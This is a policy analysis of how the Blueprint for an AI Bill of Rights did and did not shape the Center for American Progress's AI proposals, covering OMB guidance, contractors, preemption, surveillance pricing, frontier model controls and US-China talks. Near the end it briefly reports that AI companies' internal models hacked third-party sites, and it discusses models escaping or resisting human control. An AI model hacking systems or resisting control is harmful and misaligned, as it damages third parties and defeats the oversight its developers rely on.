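The 2025 OMB memo merged safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into a single "high-impact" category, which covers largely the same systems. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories, test high-impact systems before use, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. They still had to stop using a system that did not meet the minimum practices. Friedler and Selbst found this continuity more striking than the changes.

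They explained it partly by the two statutes, which still required OMB to issue guidance and had given legal weight to the principles in Trump's 2020 order. Some senior officials had also worked on AI policy in earlier administrations, and OMB may not have wanted to write a memo and consult the public all over again. Agencies also need such practical instructions whoever is president.

OMB dropped the duties to notify people after an adverse decision and to offer an opt-out, which were among the practices in the 2024 memo closest to individual rights. It also removed elections and many education uses from the list of systems presumed to be high-impact, and the words "equity" and "bias" from the text.

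Some cuts are hard to interpret because OMB was plainly trying to write a shorter document. Friedler and Selbst think the weaker language on discrimination was probably deliberate. The 2024 memo had told agencies to reduce harmful bias even where it was legal. The new memo told them to look for harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights law, and to make "appropriate mitigations".

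Trump narrowed the protection further with a separate order rejecting disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if they were unintended. Most algorithmic discrimination takes this form, including the gap in the hypothetical benefits program. An agency using that program in 2025 would still have had to test it and let rejected applicants appeal. But it could more easily have decided that the gap needed no correction, and the memo no longer required it to tell applicants that AI had contributed to their rejection.

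## How the rights framing shaped CAP's wider AI agenda

Before the Blueprint existed, CAP's *How To Regulate Tech*, a 2021 framework for online services by Erin Simpson and Adam Conner, favored principles-based regulation, in which the law sets broad duties and a regulator works out the details. Conner also wrote CAP's 2023 demand for an AI order, so his preference for broad principles cannot have come from the Blueprint alone.

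Much of the 2021 framework was about economic power. CAP's press release lists separate rules for online infrastructure companies and a test to identify digital gatekeepers. Simpson and Conner also wanted to give existing sector regulators more power to investigate and more expert support, and they expected to combine new statutes with older ones. CAP's 2023 AI proposals have much the same structure. Existing agencies would use their powers first, and Congress would later name a regulator that could write detailed rules.

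In November 2022, a month after the Blueprint came out, the Center for American Progress (2022) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, for rules on how companies collect and profit from personal data. It cited its own 2021 report, which it called "foundational". The Blueprint seems to have given CAP a White House list of AI principles for an approach it already had.

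### Demands that individual rights do not explain

CAP's 2023 proposals also included a national jobs plan, a review of competition in the AI market, tracking of advanced chips, and a presidential power to shut down dangerous AI. Of these, only the shutdown power is closely related to the Blueprint's five principles.

A company could replace its bookkeepers with software that is accurate, treats all customers alike, protects their data and gives clear explanations. The company would have followed every principle in the Blueprint, but the bookkeepers would still lose their jobs. The case for helping them rests on economic security and on who should share in the gains from AI.

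Competition is only weakly connected to individual rights. People can avoid one company's system more easily when a competitor offers an alternative. But a monopoly could raise prices and keep out new firms while still respecting every customer's rights, so the competition review needs an economic justification. Chip tracking needs a security justification because it would let the government see who has the hardware to train powerful models before those models have affected anyone.

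The shutdown power is closer to the Blueprint because OSTP's safety principle includes the option of not deploying a system. But OSTP was mostly concerned with tools that affect particular people, such as patients or job applicants. An emergency power over AI would protect the whole population and also add to the president's power. Someone who starts from individual rights would normally want courts to be able to check that power.

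### Extending the safeguards through existing law

*Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone*, a February 2024 CAP report by Shahi, Conner and colleagues, urged developers and deployers to safeguard their systems and do more to reduce the risks of use by third parties. This advice applies the Blueprint's safety principle to products that their developers cannot test in every setting because other companies build on them.

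A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI legislation in May. In CAP's *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, Gaspard replied that AI tools had to be "safe, effective, and free from discrimination". This wording is close to the names of the Blueprint's first two principles, though he did not mention the document. He also wanted a ban on biased tools, "full stop", whereas OSTP had allowed an organization to justify a remaining disparity in writing. Gaspard thought that in any law, Congress should at least consider prohibiting or restricting automated firing and life-and-death health care decisions.

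In June, CAP and Governing for Impact (GFI), a regulatory policy group, published a much longer set of proposals that identified more than 80 ways to apply existing laws to AI. According to CAP's *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*, the proposals were for the White House, financial regulators, and the departments of Labor, Education, and Housing and Urban Development. The two groups presented them as options for discussion and expected agencies to examine each one further before acting.

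CAP had failed to persuade OMB to close the gap on grants in its 2024 memo. In the chapter *The White House*, CAP and GFI proposed closing it by a different legal route, using OMB's power to tell agencies how to award federal money. OMB had used guidance of this kind in 2023 to apply "Buy America" requirements to grant recipients.

Suppose a city police department applies for a federal grant to buy software that predicts crime. Under the proposal, the grant announcement would warn applicants that the agency would assess the risks of their AI. The department would describe the software and its steps to reduce those risks. The agency would consider, among other things, whether the software might keep the department from meeting its legal obligations, such as those under civil rights law. The agency could make disparity testing a condition of the grant and publish its risk analysis with the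 award.

This was weaker than the demand in the August 2023 letter, which would have obliged grant recipients to follow the Blueprint. OMB would only have urged agencies to set conditions, and only where the grant's statute allowed it. CAP and GFI also left the exact form of the risk analysis for further study. They had reviewed the legal powers one by one and found those over grants fairly limited.

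The proposal for contractors was firmer because the 1949 purchasing law that Conner had cited in 2023 lets the president impose binding conditions on companies with federal contracts. Those companies employ one in five American workers. The Labor Department had issued guidance in April 2024 on discrimination when contractors use AI to hire people, but it was nonbinding and did not cover software that manages people after they start work.

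If a federal agency used software to time its workers' tasks and pick out the slowest for dismissal, the system would be presumed rights-impacting under the OMB memo, and the agency would have to test it for disparities. Workers at a warehouse company with a federal contract had no such protection if their employer used the same software. CAP and GFI wanted the council that writes the government's purchasing rules to issue a regulation protecting all employees of federal contractors. If the council had copied the memo's practices, the warehouse company would have had to test its software too.

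Such a regulation would have been awkward to defend legally, because the 1949 law is about economy and efficiency in purchasing. The government would have had to show that a rule protecting workers' rights also helped with purchasing, perhaps because badly designed tracking software causes injuries and staff turnover that raise costs. Courts had accepted some antidiscrimination conditions under this law in the 1970s, but more recently they had blocked President Biden's vaccine-or-test mandate for contractors and his $15 minimum wage for their workers. CAP and GFI argued that the reasoning in those cases did not apply to AI management tools, but an employer would probably have sued anyway.

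CAP and GFI also proposed testing financial institutions' AI systems under extreme conditions. If many banks' trading programs sold the same assets at once, people who had never dealt with those banks could lose their savings. The tests are meant to keep the financial system stable, an aim that none of the Blueprint's five principles covers.

The White House chapter cites the Blueprint as an earlier step by the administration and as a source on biased hiring software. But CAP and GFI took their standard for grant recipients from the OMB memo, presumably because it had definitions, a list of uses and the force of an instruction. Biden had only about seven months left in office by then. Once President Trump revoked the 2023 order and OMB replaced the memo, many of these proposals lost much of their basis.

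### Preemption, deregulation and pricing

In November 2025 CAP published a report opposing federal preemption of state AI laws. In it, CAP called for minimum federal protections that states could exceed, and for limits on algorithmic discrimination. The main text does not name the Blueprint, although protection from algorithmic discrimination is one of the Blueprint's five principles.

CAP's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, from January 2028. Illinois could keep this requirement under a federal floor that did not mention audits, but a broad preemption law could cancel it without requiring federal audits instead.

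The Blueprint does not settle whether the federal government or the states should protect people. A strong national statute could give everyone the same rights and spare companies from dealing with 50 sets of rules, which is the usual argument for preemption. CAP's position therefore depends on a political judgment that Congress is unlikely to replace the state protections it preempts. CAP still opposed preemption in April 2026, when it held an event defending state laws on AI, child safety and privacy.

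CAP's September 2026 report on the SANDBOX Act also focused on keeping existing protections. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in 2025. It would create an OSTP-run program to waive federal rules for AI products. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz presented it as a way to simplify regulation while preserving accountability. Nicole Alvarez and Conner, in CAP's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), called it an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

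The bill's definitions give their criticism some support. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would allow waivers of agencies' guidance and even of rules that Congress expressly required an agency to write. In CAP's earlier work, Nelson, Conner and the report with GFI had all relied on existing law to protect people until Congress passed something new. A waiver from the program, which the office that wrote the Blueprint would run, could exempt a company from some of those rules.

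CAP's work matches the Blueprint most closely on surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to decide how much to charge each customer. In August 2026 the FTC proposed to warn companies that hiding this practice could violate the law against unfair or deceptive practices, as Hong (2026) reported in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*. CAP thought disclosure was not enough. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), it called for limits on harmful uses of personal data and for meaningful consumer control over how businesses use that data to set prices.

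A grocery app might work out that a customer has a new baby and raise the price of infant formula. With disclosure alone, the parent would learn that personal data affected the price but might still have to pay it. This problem resembles OSTP's objection to relying on terms of service to protect privacy. CAP's interest in data rules predated the Blueprint, though, and continued after it. In April 2025, Alvarez wrote an article for CAP recommending four protections for Congress to put in a privacy law.

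### Frontier models, China and the military

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to them for weeks. OpenAI then restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed.

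In CAP's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argued that these steps amounted to a licensing system without a statute. The administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, without anyone outside knowing.

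Conner was open to some restrictions on models. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and in July 2023 he and Shahi had wanted government approval for the riskiest uses of AI. He wanted Congress to create a proper legal process, which might include a temporary presidential power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its actions, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress might be able to override them. This looks like a more careful version of the shutdown power in CAP's 2023 proposals.

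Conner's argument involves different rights from those in the Blueprint. OSTP wanted to protect people from bad automated decisions, while Conner worried about a president who could punish companies, favor his own party or secretly dictate what a model may output.

CAP's report on China is less closely related to the Blueprint. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace", or deliberately slow, the automation of AI development. In September, Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz said American officials should raise this at planned talks with China.

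Conner and his coauthors proposed an emergency communications channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Both countries would publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. They thought the United States might publish some of this research even if China did not, since a safer Chinese model would reduce the danger to everyone. They argued that the talks required self-interest more than trust, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power.

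In 2023 Conner had dismissed the proposed six-month pause, partly because he did not expect competing companies to stop. He still had that worry in 2026, but now looked to the two governments to deal with it. The prospects were poor. Two days before the report came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American delegation, had said that the United States could not pause because China would not. In CAP's *Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* of 1 October, Michael Clark and Fritz concluded that the administration had failed to secure meaningful wins on AI.

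An opt-out, a notice or a disparity test would not help the victims of a model that had escaped its developer's control. The safety principle comes closest of the five to covering this risk, but OSTP's examples were mostly tools with a defined job, such as predicting sepsis. The principle did not address a model that might resist human control.

In CAP's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), Allison McManus asked Congress in October to use the annual defense bill to make the Defense Department uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Her demand is closer to the August 2023 letter, which ruled out exemptions for national security, than to the Blueprint.

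### The same principles or a new agenda

| Subject and date | CAP's main position | Closest Blueprint principle | Whether CAP names the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State preemption, November 2025 | A federal floor and limits on algorithmic discrimination | Algorithmic discrimination | Not in the main text |
| Frontier model licensing, August 2026 | A statute, possibly with a temporary and reviewable power to restrict models | Safe and effective systems, in part | No |
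| US-China talks, September 2026 | Discuss pacing and agree on five joint steps | Safe and effective systems, loosely | Not in the five proposals |
| SANDBOX Act, September 2026 | Opposition to broad waivers of federal rules | None directly | Not in the summary |
| Surveillance pricing, September 2026 | Limits on data use, and consumer control | Data privacy | Not in the summary |
| Military AI, October 2026 | Guardrails in the defense bill | Safe and effective systems, in part | Not in the summary |

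The omission of the Blueprint's name is weak evidence that CAP abandoned it. Gaspard had already left the name out in May 2024, when Biden was still president and CAP was asking agencies to extend the safeguards that came from the Blueprint. By 2026 CAP was addressing President Trump's FTC and a Republican senator's bill, and citing a Biden white paper would probably not have helped. CAP was still asking for protections against discrimination and the misuse of data.

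However, those protections do not prove that the Blueprint shaped CAP's later work. Civil rights groups had fought algorithmic discrimination for years before OSTP wrote about it, and CAP had its own history of work on data. Stronger evidence would be a demand that is unusual outside the Blueprint, such as the right to choose a human alternative. None of the main positions in the table includes one.

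CAP's list of AI publications and events is also good evidence that its attention moved. The list has twelve items from 23 June to 22 October 2026, and their titles and summaries do not mention discrimination or civil rights. Five concern frontier models or relations with China, and two are about military AI. Only the two on surveillance pricing are mainly about how a business uses AI on an individual. This is a rough count, because one-line summaries leave out a lot and the list includes work by CAP's foreign policy and economics staff.

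CAP's AI agenda also includes economic power again. In October 2026 Aurelia Glass argued for sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry, to protect workers while AI changes their jobs. Under the Blueprint, a worker whom software had marked for dismissal could ask for a human to review the decision, whereas a union could bargain over whether employers should use the software at all.

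CAP's 2023 proposals already covered most of these subjects, including jobs, competition, chips and dangerous models. CAP worked on them more after Mythos and the hacking incidents made the dangers of frontier models harder to ignore. The Blueprint is a good guide to what CAP wants when software makes decisions about individual people, but it explains little of CAP's work on frontier models, China or the labor market.
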